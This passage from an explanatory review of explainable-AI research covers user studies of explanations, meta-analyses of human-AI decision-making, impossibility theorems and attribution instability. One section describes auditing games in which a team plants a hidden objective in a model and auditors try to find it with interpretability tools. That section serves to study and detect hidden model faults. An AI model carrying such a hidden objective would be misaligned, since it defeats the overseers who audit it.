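The ratings also overlapped heavily, with correlations of about 0.99 between satisfaction and understandability and about 0.96 between decision support and trust. People seem to have given their overall opinion on each scale instead of judging each quality separately, and Naveed and colleagues treat the differences between the scales as provisional. A high rating for decision support means that people felt helped, but their decisions could still have been worse.

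In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, described below, people judged beer reviews with a model's help. Of those who saw only the model's confidence score, 57 per cent found the help useful, compared with 70 per cent of those who also saw highlights chosen by a person. The highlights did not make people's decisions more accurate.

Professionals may be judging explanations in the same way. In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. About three-quarters said explanation methods had helped moderately or significantly. But 44 per cent said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality, and only 12 per cent had run a user study.

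### How often do researchers test explanations on people?

*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) found 18,254 papers on explainability. Only 253 had terms such as "user evaluation" in the title or abstract, and 128 of those, or 0.7 per cent of the total, tested a method on people.

Counts based on abstracts probably understate the share of explainability papers with user studies, because they miss studies that the abstract doesn't mention. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three large machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. The model identified user studies in 11 per cent of the papers and claims to have tested faithfulness in 56 per cent. These figures are also rough, since the model's answers matched the researchers' own on 22 of the 25 questions they checked.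 An earlier review of 300 papers, which Suh and colleagues cite, found that one in five involved real users.

Some of these tests reveal little. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues counted, 13 omitted the number of participants. In many, participants said only whether something was explainable, or chose between the new method and an obviously bad alternative.

### Explanations compared with a confidence score

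Bansal and colleagues listed eight earlier studies in which people did better with a model and its explanations than on their own. In all eight, the model alone would have done better still. The researchers therefore set up tasks in which people and the model were about equally accurate, so that each could correct some of the other's mistakes.

The study recruited 1,626 people online. Some read 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews and judged whether each was positive, and others answered 20 logic questions from a law-school entrance test. The comparison group saw the model's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, which for reviews meant highlighted text and for the logic questions a short written argument. About 100 people in each group completed the task.

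On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the model 84 per cent. People who saw the model's answer and confidence were right 89 per cent of the time. When they also saw highlights supporting that answer, they were right 88 per cent of the time, which was not a significant difference. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either.

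The confidence score left little room for explanations to improve people's accuracy. The model was right on 24 of the 25 reviews where it was most confident, and on 18 of the other 25. Someone who accepted the model's answer in the confident half and ignored it in the rest, where they got 82 per cent right, would score (24 + 20.5) ÷ 50, or 89 per cent, the same as the comparison group. To improve on that score, an explanation would have to help people spot the model's one mistake in the confident half or judge more of the other reviews correctly.

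The logic questions tested something slightly different, the effect of plausible reasons. The researchers adapted some of the arguments from a test-preparation book and wrote the rest themselves, so the arguments supported an answer without describing how the model had reached it. A faithful account of the model might have had a different effect.

### Random highlights that improved decisions

Guo and colleagues re-estimated how useful explanations were for these reviews and in an older experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

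| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Highlights from an attribution method | +10 (7 to 13) |
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Two similar reviews | +8 (4 to 11) |
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Random highlights | +7 (3 to 10) |
| Book reviews | Highlights for the model's answer | +1 (0 to 2) |
| Beer reviews | Highlights for the model's answer | −1 (−2 to 0) |
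| Beer reviews | Highlights for both answers | −2 (−3 to −1) |

The random highlights contained no information about the model or the review, yet they raised accuracy by seven points, probably because people are very bad at this task. In two such experiments that Bansal and colleagues list, people alone were right 51 and 55 per cent of the time, while the models were right about 87 per cent. Anything that persuades people to accept the model's answer more often will therefore make them more accurate, and highlighted words may do that by making the answer look justified.

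A trial that compared the real highlights with no highlights, and left out the random ones, would have reported a ten-point gain. The results for the random highlights show that most of this gain may have nothing to do with what the explanation contained. The remaining three points are uncertain because the two intervals overlap.

Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation calculated from a model's input and output would add nothing for an ideal decision-maker, who would already have both in full and know how they relate to the right answer. Real people can still benefit, because an explanation may draw their attention to something in the input they would have missed. On the beer and book reviews, though, people's own decisions already reflected most of the relevant information in the explanations. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend first testing people without explanations, to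 see whether explanations could improve their decisions.

### When an explanation makes a wrong answer convincing

People over-rely on a model when they accept wrong answers that they could have rejected. An explanation can increase over-reliance without lowering average accuracy, because it also makes people accept more right answers. The two effects add up as follows:

usefulness = (share of right model answers × change in people's accuracy on them) + (share of wrong model answers × change in people's accuracy on them)

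Suppose a model is right 84 per cent of the time, and an explanation raises people's accuracy by one percentage point when the model is right and lowers it by five when the model is wrong. The overall change is 0.84 × 1 − 0.16 × 5, a gain of only 0.04 points. If data drift then lowers the model's accuracy to 70 per cent and people react to the explanations as before, the change becomes 0.70 × 1 − 0.30 × 5, a loss of 0.8 points. Explanations that once had little overall effect can therefore make decisions worse when the model becomes less accurate.

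Bansal and colleagues found that, on the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations instead improved accuracy by 5 per cent when the model was wrong. Most people working alone got those reviews right, so people working with the model may have noticed its errors and become more suspicious of it.

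To reduce over-reliance, the researchers tried an adaptive design. When the model's confidence was high, the design showed an explanation for only the model's answer. When confidence was low, it also highlighted the best evidence for the opposite answer. People then agreed with the model less often when its confidence was low, as the researchers had hoped. But rejecting a doubtful answer only helps if the person can find the right one, and people's overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

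Other designs make people think before they accept an answer. Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2021 that such "cognitive forcing functions" can reduce over-reliance, according to Guo and colleagues. Screen layout may also matter. For the logic questions, Bansal and colleagues put the model's answer in a separate panel, and people more often used it to check a decision they had already made.

Language models make the problem more pressing because they can write a fluent reason for almost any answer. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied non-experts who used an AI system to check factual claims. It varied the type of explanation, the system's certainty and whether its advice was correct, and let participants open the underlying evidence. Participants opened the evidence less often when they had a written explanation, but relied on it when the explanation seemed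 inadequate or flawed. This protects them from explanations that look bad, but they have no such reason to check a well-written explanation of a wrong answer.

### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. Because the experiments measure performance on different scales, the analyst divides each difference in average score by the standard deviation of the scores, which gives an effect size called g. If people average 60 points with a standard deviation of 10, a g of 0.5 means a gain of five points.

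*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own (g = −0.23). Explanations from the AI made no significant difference to either result, and neither did showing its confidence.

Explanations may still help in some cases. The analysis compared experiments with explanations to experiments without them, and these also differed in their tasks, participants and models. An average over such different experiments can hide a gain of ten points in one task and a small loss in another.

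The same team's newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers generative AI, mostly in more recent studies. AI agents searched the literature, chose 420 papers and extracted 1,955 effect sizes. As in the earlier analysis, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most studies never tested the AI by itself. This time, however, the gain over people alone was significantly larger when the AI explained itself (p = 0.002).

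This result is encouraging, but it doesn't measure usefulness as defined above, because the gain is over people with no AI at all and the comparison is again between different experiments. Studies in which the AI gave explanations may also have used more capable models or easier tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues call the result exploratory because such characteristics overlap across studies. They also did not correct for the number of characteristics they tested. The result would still be significant after a standard correction for about 25 tests, though, so chance is a smaller concern than the differences between experiments.

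The automated method adds some uncertainty. A second AI agent checked the numbers from 30 papers and found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. But the researchers say every stage still needs larger independent checks, including the effect sizes and how the agents recorded characteristics such as explanations.

### Doctors and other specialists

Most participants in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues and Naveed and colleagues had no special training in the task, so the results may not apply to a doctor who has treated thousands of patients.

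The two meta-analyses differ on whether the type of participant matters. In the 2024 analysis, it made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, gained less from AI than other participants did. Neither result isolates the effect of an explanation on specialists.

Skill relative to the model may matter more than job title. In the 2024 analysis, when people were better than the AI at a task, the two together beat either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One study cited by Vaccaro and colleagues used the same design for different tasks. People identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. The researchers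 suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the model.

If so, a specialist might need explanations less than a novice, or might get more out of them because she can tell when a reason makes no medical sense. These experiments can't show which is true. A study that Bansal and colleagues list, on predicting dangerously low blood oxygen, can't either, because the figures don't include people who had the model without explanations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, people scored 0.66 alone and 0.78 with the model and its explanations, while the model alone scored 0.81.

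Guo and colleagues examined a biopsy decision using real chest X-rays and radiology reports, but derived the "human" decisions from the reports with a fixed rule. Four kinds of explanation, including SHAP, contained little information that those decisions didn't already reflect, while the X-rays contained much more. A trial with radiologists could turn out differently, because an explanation might help them notice something in the image.

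Such trials are hard to run on a useful scale. Suh and colleagues found several papers that tested an explanation on only two or three specialists. They also cite evidence that specialists can be vastly overconfident about how well they understand explanation methods they helped design, so asking them whether they understand can't replace testing them.

### Searching a model for a hidden fault

Unlike a doctor who uses a model, an engineer who audits one has to find out what is wrong with it in general, and may not know what to look for. Researchers can test how well people do this with an auditing game, in which one team plants a hidden objective in a model and other teams try to find it. Because the first team knows the objective, it can check whether the others found it.

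Researchers can measure what interpretability tools contribute only if some of the teams searching for the objective work without them, with the same time and the same access to the model and its training data. Otherwise, researchers might credit the tools when a team found the objective by reading the data or questioning the model.

Guo and colleagues ran a much simpler audit, using a language model, Qwen3-14B, as the auditor instead of people. They trained one model on data that included toxic comments and another on data without them. The auditor received an input and an explanation listing one to five features from a sparse autoencoder, and had to determine whether the model it was auditing had been trained on toxic comments.

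One or two features did not improve the simulated auditor's accuracy. Its accuracy rose by two percentage points with three features, three points with four, and four points with five. Yet three features already contained nearly all the information an ideal auditor would need to do as well as possible, and the simulated auditor failed to use it. A trial with people would have to establish whether they do better or worse.

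The task was also easier than a real audit because the auditor knew which fault to look for. Knowing what to look for also helped Kassem and colleagues recognise the right features in their fine-tuned models. An auditor who didn't know could examine a list of features, see nothing alarming and wrongly conclude that the model is safe. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding as a risk of interpretability.

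### Weeks of use and a changed model

Participants in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues spent about 15 minutes with a model that never changed. After each review, they learned whether their answer was correct, so they could discover where the model failed. One participant judging book reviews stopped following the model's advice after two wrong answers. Another, judging beer reviews, made several mistakes alone and then switched to following the model every time.

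A hospital doctor gets slower and less reliable feedback. If she treats a patient after an alert and the patient stays well, the treatment may have worked or the alert may have been false. She might need months to learn where the model fails, and a short experiment can't show whether explanations help her learn faster or whether she stops reading them after the first week. The pooled results in *AutoAnalysis* don't settle how working with AI affects learning or skill retention either. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) addresses part of the problem by recommending how to define and measure effects when people use an algorithm repeatedly.

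What the doctor has learned about the model can also become wrong when the hospital updates it. For example, a hospital might have 100 patients, 30 of them on dialysis. The old model is right about 15 of the dialysis patients and 65 of the others, or 80 in total. The doctor has learned to ignore it for dialysis patients, 24 of whom she judges correctly herself, and to follow it for everyone else.

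| | Old model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, dialysis patients (30) | 15 | 27 |
| Model right, other patients (70) | 65 | 61 |
| Model alone, total | 80 | 88 |
| Doctor who ignores it for dialysis patients, total | 24 + 65 = 89 | 24 + 61 = 85 |

After the update, the model is right about eight more patients, but the doctor makes the right decision for four fewer. She still overrides the model where it has become better than she is, and trusts it where it has become less accurate. The hospital would miss the problem if it tested only the model.

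An explanation could help her adjust. Suppose the old model overestimated the risk of dialysis patients because it relied on creatinine, a blood measurement that is high in most of them anyway. If the explanations showed creatinine before the update but not afterwards, she would have a reason to reconsider her habit. If she then followed the new model for all patients, she would be right about 88 of them. An explanation that kept showing creatinine after the model had stopped relying on it would reinforce the old habit.

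To learn whether doctors notice such a change, the hospital would have to test doctors who had used the old version long enough to form habits, and compare their decisions after the update with and without the explanations. It can't learn this from people who are new to the model, because they have no old habits to correct.

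## Can one explanation be faithful, consistent and usable at once?

A doctor between patients has time to read perhaps three sentences about a risk score, and those sentences must be true of the model the hospital is running now. Several researchers have published proofs that no explanation can meet every demand of this kind. A valid proof would apply to every method, including future ones, but it would rule out only the exact combination of properties it defines. None of these proofs shows that faithfulness conflicts with consistency over time.

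### Can a short explanation be exact?

The Kolmogorov complexity of a text or a function is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A one-line program can print "01" a million times, so that text has low complexity, but the results of a million coin tosses usually have no description much shorter than the full list.

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats an explanation as a simpler function that stands in for the model. If the explanation's shortest program is shorter than the model's by more than a small constant, the two must give different outputs for at least one input. If they agreed on every input, the explanation's program would also compute the model, so the model's shortest program could not be longer than the explanation's.

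The result is sound but weak. It concerns the length of the shortest program that reproduces the model, not the number of weights, so a network with a billion weights that had learned a simple rule would have a short exact explanation. The difference it guarantees between the explanation and the model may also be trivial. A ten-line rule that matched a model for every patient except one would not be an exact explanation, but most doctors would be glad to have it.

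Rao goes further and argues that no regulator can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error. But the proof guarantees only an error as large as the smallest possible difference between two outputs, which may be negligible. If the hospital reports risk in whole percentage points, the guaranteed error is one point for one patient, however complex the model is.

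Another of the theorems does concern large errors. It covers functions that assign "yes" or "no" at random to every possible input. According to the theorem, any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of answers is wrong for at least a quarter of the inputs. This can't be right as published, because an explanation that lists the correct answers for 90 per cent of the inputs and gives "no" for the rest is shorter than the table and wrong for only about 5 per cent. The argument does work for explanations less than about a sixth as long as the table. But trained networks, unlike random tables, predict well for new patients because they have learned regularities, which a short explanation can describe.

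The length of an accurate explanation also depends on the number of inputs. One way to explain a smooth model is to divide each input's range into ten intervals and list a typical output for every combination. Two inputs need 100 entries, and 40 inputs need 10⁴⁰. Rao concludes that accurate explanations of smooth functions grow exponentially with the number of inputs, but this is only the worst case. A model that adds up 40 weighted readings is also smooth, and its 40 weights explain it exactly. Rao also notes that real data may vary in far fewer ways than there are inputs, which makes shorter explanations possible.

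### When the model performs well in a complex environment

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, add the model's performance to the problem. They prove that four conditions cannot all hold together:

- The environment is complex, so the right output is hard to compute from the input.
- The model performs well, so it gives the right outputs a high probability.
- People can understand the explanation.
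- The explanation is completely faithful, so a program could use it to calculate the model's output probabilities to any precision.

They don't have to define what people can understand. Nobody can absorb an explanation that is too long to read, so they only need to show that no short one exists. A long but repetitive explanation is no exception, because it could be rewritten as a short one.

The inequality behind the theorem makes sense if we think of data compression. Suppose a language model receives a prompt x, and the right reply is y. With a completely faithful explanation, we can calculate the probability Q that the model gives to each possible reply. We can then pick out y with a code that uses short codewords for likely replies and long ones for unlikely replies, which takes about −log₂ Q(y | x) bits. The explanation and the codeword together are a recipe for producing y from x.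 They can't be shorter than the shortest such recipe, whose length is C(y | x):

−log₂ Q(y | x) + length of the explanation in bits ≥ C(y | x), approximately

The approximation leaves out a constant and a term that grows only logarithmically with the explanation's length. The theorem averages both sides over prompts and replies.

Suppose the shortest recipe takes 100,000 bits on average and a good model needs codewords of 20,000 bits. The explanation for a single prompt then takes about 80,000 bits, or 11,400 characters at seven bits each. A much worse model, with codewords of 95,000 bits, could have an explanation of about 700 characters.

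The right-hand side can never be much larger than the reply, because one recipe is to print the reply. The theorem therefore matters for long outputs such as texts and images, which Suzuki and Wang have in mind. It puts almost no limit on explanations of the hospital's risk score, since a whole number from 0 to 100 takes only seven bits. The limit could become substantial if the explanation also had to reproduce the network's activations, which can count as part of the output under the theorem.

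A reply can also be hard to compute just because it is random. Even a good model then needs long codewords, and by the inequality the explanation has little left to supply. Suzuki and Wang argue that this is not true in general. But nobody can calculate the complexity of a real environment, and they offer only a hypothesis that good text generation needs a long program. Their evidence is that text generators performed poorly before large language models.

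They also state that the theorem covers only completely faithful explanations, and they leave open how short an explanation can be if it can contain some error. They recommend explaining the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application.

Both sets of results concern explanations that reproduce a model's outputs, not explanations that report what caused them. A causal explanation such as "putting the three o'clock oxygen reading back lowers the score by eight points" is short and can be exactly true, even though it reproduces almost none of the model's behavior.

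### Two models that rank the same inputs in opposite orders

Suppose a lender's model uses an applicant's income and debt-to-income ratio. The two are strongly correlated, so a model can be about equally accurate whether it relies mainly on one or the other. Income may rank as the most important feature after one training run, and the debt ratio after another with a different seed. The lender's letter to a rejected applicant would then cite insufficient income in one case and excessive debt in the other.

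Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, use this example to illustrate a contradiction between three demands on a ranking of inputs:

- Faithful: an input with a higher attribution in a model ranks higher for that model.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every retrained model.
- Complete: there are no ties.

For the proof, suppose income has the higher attribution in model A and the debt ratio has the higher attribution in model B. A ranking without ties must rank one above the other. Since the ranking is the same for every model, it is unfaithful to model B if it ranks income higher and to model A if it ranks the debt ratio higher.

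The proof assumes only that two such models exist. Caraker and colleagues give a reason to expect them when two inputs play interchangeable roles in the data. Swapping those inputs in one model produces an equally accurate model with the two attributions swapped.

The three authors describe themselves as independent researchers, and the title page lists no journal or conference, so the paper may not have been peer reviewed. They verified the proof with Lean, a program that checks each logical step. This confirms that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true of real models.

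The demand for stability is also questionable. Models A and B reach their predictions in different ways, so a temporally consistent explanation should change when the lender replaces one with the other. An applicant whom model B rejected gains nothing from a ranking that also has to fit model A. The conflict in Lin and colleagues' gymnastics videos had a similar cause, because their consistency score tracked the gymnast whether or not the model did. Disagreement between SAEs trained with different seeds is a different problem, because the language model stays the same and only the tool changes.

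It makes sense to expect the ranking to stay stable across retraining if the lender presents it as a fact about borrowers, or about what any well-trained model would use. In that case, the contradiction is a real obstacle.

### How often do the rankings change?

If two inputs are interchangeable, either is equally likely to rank higher, but most correlated inputs are not interchangeable. In Caraker and colleagues' synthetic lending data, income and the debt ratio had a correlation of 0.99, but their order flipped only 8 per cent of the time across 25 models. In a set of 32,581 real loans, they found no unstable pairs. Applicants' age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86 in that set, but age contributed about three times as much, so the order was stable.

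The result was much worse in a simulation that split income into five correlated parts, such as salary and bonus. For 43 per cent of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason given would have depended on which of 25 models the lender used.

It is unclear how much two inputs must differ in effect before their order stops changing. For inputs with a correlation of 0.9 and the same modest difference in effect, one of the paper's tables gives a flip rate of 48 per cent and another gives zero.

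To find out how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets. They counted a dataset as unstable if at least three of the 20 models disagreed with the majority about the order of any pair of correlated inputs. By this test, 52 datasets, or 68 per cent, were unstable.

The paper's introduction wrongly presents the 68 per cent figure as the share of datasets in which the most important input changes. The test also counts swaps lower in the ranking, such as between the fifteenth and sixteenth inputs. Datasets with more inputs have more pairs that can fail, and 93 per cent of those with at least 20 inputs were unstable, compared with 35 per cent of the rest. Caraker and colleagues call 68 per cent a lower bound because 20 models can miss an unstable pair. But the test can also wrongly flag a pair as unstable. A pair whose order differs in only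 5 per cent of all possible models would still reach the threshold of three in 20 about 8 per cent of the time, and a dataset with many inputs has many pairs for which this could happen.

All the models in the survey were built with XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, so none were neural networks. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained 20 small neural networks on one dataset of breast-tumour measurements. Of the 435 pairs of inputs, 87 per cent were unstable, compared with 37 per cent for XGBoost. When they explained a single network 20 times to measure the noise in SHAP itself, only 11 per cent of pairs were unstable, so most of the disagreement came from differences between the networks. Some of it may reflect changes in the data, since the XGBoost figure fell to 23 per cent when every model had the same training and test patients.

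The evidence for language models is weaker still. The researchers fine-tuned DistilBERT five times, compared how much attention neighbouring words received, and found that about 14.5 per cent of the pairs were unstable. They call this result preliminary. It covers only 59 pairs of words and relies on attention weights, which are a doubtful guide to why a model produces a given output. The proof applies to any two deep networks that rank inputs in opposite orders, but we can't tell from these experiments how often that happens in large networks.

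### Averaging over many models

Caraker and colleagues propose a remedy called DASH. A lender using it would train many models with different seeds, average each input's SHAP scores across them, and report a tie when two averages are too close to separate. DASH therefore drops the requirement that the ranking have no ties.

The number of models needed depends on the gap, Δ, between the two inputs' average scores, and on the noise, σ, which is the standard deviation of their difference from one model to the next. To get the order wrong at most 5 per cent of the time, the lender needs:

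number of models = 2.71 × σ² ÷ Δ²

The constant, 2.71, is 1.645 squared, because a normally distributed quantity falls more than 1.645 standard deviations below its mean 5 per cent of the time. If the noise is three times the gap, a single model gets the order wrong about 37 per cent of the time, and the lender needs 25 models (2.71 × 9 = 24.4, rounded up). If the noise is ten times the gap, the lender needs 271 models.

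It takes more models to confirm the order than to get it right. Caraker and colleagues treat a pair as unresolved if the average difference is less than 1.96 standard errors. With 25 models and noise three times the gap, the expected difference is √25 ÷ 3, or about 1.67 standard errors. The lender would therefore report a tie more often than not, even though the averaged order is probably correct. The expected difference reaches 1.96 standard errors at about 35 models.

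For the least stable pair in the tumour data, the formula calls for averaging about 120 models. The researchers trained 50. They report that the pair's order still flipped 30 per cent of the time with averages of 25 models and never with averages of 50. But 50 models allow only one average of 50, so the absence of flips may mean nothing. The cost of training also limits the method to small models. Training 25 sets of decision trees can take minutes, but few organisations could afford to train 25 versions of a large language model.

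A more basic objection is that the average describes a family of models rather than the one that made the decision. Suppose income accounts for 80 per cent of the attribution in the deployed model and the debt ratio for 20 per cent, while half of the retrained models have the same split and half have the opposite. The average is 50 per cent each. If the lender tells a rejected applicant that the two mattered equally, it misdescribes the model used to reject her.

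Caraker and colleagues accept the distinction. They say DASH explains what the class of models learns, and that someone debugging a deployed model should see that model's own scores, with a warning about instability. But they also recommend the average for letters to rejected applicants, who want to know about one decision by one model.

The lender could remove the objection by basing its decisions on the average output of all 25 models. SHAP is linear, so the scores for an average of several models equal the average of their scores. The averaged scores would therefore describe the system that made the decisions. However, the lender would have to average the signed scores, whereas DASH averages their absolute values.

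### What an exact attribution can leave out

An attribution can be calculated perfectly and still not answer the reader's question. SHAP scores always add up to the difference between the model's output for one person and its average output. If a model has only one input, this fixes the input's score. Suppose equal numbers of applicants have low, medium and high savings, and two models score them as follows:

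| | Low savings | Medium savings | High savings | Average | SHAP score for medium savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 4 | 5 | 3 | +1 |
| Model B | 5 | 4 | 0 | 3 | +1 |

An applicant with medium savings gets the same attribution from both models. Saving more would raise her score from 4 to 5 in model A and lower it from 4 to 0 in model B. She can't tell from the attribution which will happen, but the lender can find out by running its model on her record with higher savings.

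Bilodeau and colleagues proved limits on attribution methods such as SHAP in 2024, according to Suzuki and Wang. Caraker and colleagues summarise that work as a proof that "completeness and linearity cannot coexist", where completeness means that the scores sum to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. The summary can't be right as worded, because SHAP has both properties.

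### Which compromises are still possible?

The hospital could use a simpler model. A scorecard with ten weights is its own exact explanation, but it may misjudge more patients than a deep network would. The theorems do not show how much accuracy must be lost, so the hospital would have to compare the two models on its own records.

A hospital that keeps the complex model can state how much error its explanations contain. Rao suggests setting limits on both length and error, and checking that some explanation can meet both. Reporting the average error is not enough, because a low average can hide large errors for a few patients. If a short rule predicts the model's score to within one point for 990 patients but is wrong by 40 points for ten others, its average error is still at most 1.4 points.

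Ties are a good choice when the order of two inputs is arbitrary. The hospital could combine the arm cuff and arterial line readings into a single entry for blood pressure. The entry's total may stay the same after retraining even if the split between the two readings changes. An engineer looking for a faulty cuff would still need the split. A tie also may not help a rejected applicant who has to choose between paying off debt and looking for a better-paid job.

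The explanation can also cover less. Rao shows that an explanation for similar patients can be at least as accurate as one of the same length for all patients. But if the score hardly varies among similar patients, a short statement such as "the risk is about 31 per cent" can match the model closely without giving any reason for the score. It would be better to limit the explanation to one question the doctor needs answered, such as which new reading has raised the score most since three o'clock.

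Different users can also have different explanations. Rao proposes choosing the range of cases, the acceptable error and the form of explanation separately for each purpose. The doctor could get one sentence about what changed, while the engineer gets the result of every intervention. Both accounts should come from the same tests on the same version of the model, so that they never contradict each other. The theorems don't show whether either account improves decisions, so the hospital would still have to test each account with the people who will use it.

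## What research is still needed?

Researchers have tests for whether explanations are faithful, consistent over time and useful, but they seldom run all of these tests on the same explanations. A hospital can't simply combine results from separate papers, because the team that found a method faithful may have used different settings and a different model from the team that tested it with doctors.

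### Five measurements of one method

Barez and colleagues propose a shared five-part framework for research on the internals of networks. They complain that researchers often report results on carefully selected examples, leave out simple baselines such as random activations, and reward persuasive explanations over faithful ones.

| Part | Question | One possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the scores match the effects of interventions? | Correlation between scores and effects |
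| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified components account for? | Share of inputs on which replacing them has a noticeable effect |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that should not matter? | Agreement between seeds |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific? | Share of the behaviour lost without them |
| Human interpretability | Can people understand and use the explanation? | Gain in people's ability to predict the model |

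Completeness matters because an explanation can be right about everything it covers and still cover very little. For methods that rebuild a network's activations, such as SAEs, one measure is:

loss recovery = (loss with activations removed − loss with rebuilt activations) ÷ (loss with activations removed − original loss)

If the three losses are 4.0, 2.2 and 2.0, the rebuilt activations recover 1.8 ÷ 2.0, or 90 per cent, of the performance. The missing 10 per cent could still include the behaviour the hospital cares about. The gap is usually larger for circuits, which Barez and colleagues estimate typically explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour.

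For the stability part, researchers repeat an analysis with other seeds, other reasonable settings and reworded inputs. Sensitivity to settings is the highest result minus the lowest, divided by the average. A method whose faithfulness is 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7 depending on its settings has a sensitivity of 0.33. Variation that large would obscure most of the differences papers report between methods.

Barez and colleagues also list agreement between checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. But training changes the model between checkpoints, so an evaluator who rewards agreement would penalise an explanation for reporting a real change. The framework therefore covers repeatability, which temporal consistency depends on, but not temporal consistency itself. To add it, the evaluator would have to intervene on both checkpoints and check whether the explanation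 changed as much as the measured effects did.

Usefulness can also go unmeasured. The framework includes two good measures of it, the gain in predicting the model and the gain in fixing its errors. But for the human part of evaluating SAEs, Barez and colleagues prioritize whether people and language models describe a feature consistently. People can agree on a label that doesn't help them do anything, so a team that followed this advice could fill in all five parts without measuring anyone's performance on a task.

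Barez and colleagues present the framework as a proposal and don't score any method on all five parts. The benchmarks they cite cover some of the framework. For example, MIB tests whether circuits and internal variables have the claimed effects, and SAEBench combines reconstruction with interventions. They admit that a complete evaluation may take too many resources for large studies, that studies with people are slow and subjective, and that a method's results may depend on the task.

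### Foundations first or practical results first?

Moshkovitz and colleagues think researchers were wrong to invent explanation methods before settling what they were for. Of the 617 papers they surveyed, 77 per cent proposed a new method and 11 per cent formally defined an explanation's objective. The 34 practitioners they questioned named 40 different methods between them. About half had picked a method because it was easy to implement, and 29 per cent because rigorous research supported it.

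They want researchers to define the problem, state which properties the explanation needs, test it on the intended task, and specify what someone can do with the result. Their example of a well-defined problem is advising a rejected loan applicant, where the goal is to find the smallest change that would alter the decision. They don't insist on faithfulness in every case, because someone who only wants to know whether to rely on one answer may not need it.

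The opposing view is that results on practical tasks should decide which tools researchers keep, whether or not they have agreed on definitions. Barez and colleagues list a "pragmatic" orientation of this kind, built around proxy tasks for safety, alongside an "ambitious" one that aims to understand a model completely. Moshkovitz and colleagues give three arguments against their own position: models change fast, while foundational work may take years; many existing methods are broken, so a theory built on them could be wasted effort; and deep learning itself advanced by trial and error long before anyone could explain why it worked.

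They answer that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, because predictions kept improving on shared benchmarks, and that explanation research has no such signal. This is fair, but it also supports the other side, since a practical task with a known answer would supply the signal. Tests of SAEs are an example. Nobody has settled what a "concept" is, yet Barez and colleagues report that when labelled examples are available, simpler supervised methods often beat SAEs at detecting and steering known concepts. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite a 2025 post in which a Google DeepMind team reported negative results for SAEs on practical tasks and lowered the priority of research on them. SAEs may still be the better choice for finding concepts that nobody has thought to label.

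A practical result does not show why a tool worked, though. In the hotel-review experiment that Guo, Ustun and Hullman re-analysed, random highlights raised people's accuracy by seven percentage points, and a team that looked only at the gain would have kept them. So even the pragmatic approach needs some of the foundations, at least a defined task, a baseline and a control explanation.

The two sides are closer than the slogans suggest. Moshkovitz and colleagues don't ask for a pause in developing methods, and their criticism does not apply to research that studies networks for scientific understanding. The remaining disagreement is about where the next year of work should go, and Moshkovitz and colleagues have the better evidence on this. Practitioners already use 40 methods, and 44 per cent of those practitioners can't tell how good their explanations are, so they probably don't need another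 method.

### Explaining existing models or building clearer ones

Most of this research explains networks that are already trained. This leaves the model unchanged, so its accuracy doesn't suffer. But training didn't require the network's parts to match anything a person can name, and the explanation is usually an approximation. The other approach is to build that requirement into the network.

In 2023, Swamy and colleagues proposed InterpretCC, in which a selecting layer picks a few groups of inputs for each patient and a separate small network handles each group. They hope to avoid losing accuracy by using more inputs for harder cases. They claim complete certainty that the explanation is accurate, because the small networks never receive the unselected inputs. That claim is too strong if the selecting layer reads the whole record. A nurse's note could then affect the score by changing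 which groups the layer picks, even if none of those groups includes the note. The list of selected inputs also doesn't show how the small networks used them.

A more radical design removes most of a network's connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models at OpenAI on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error.

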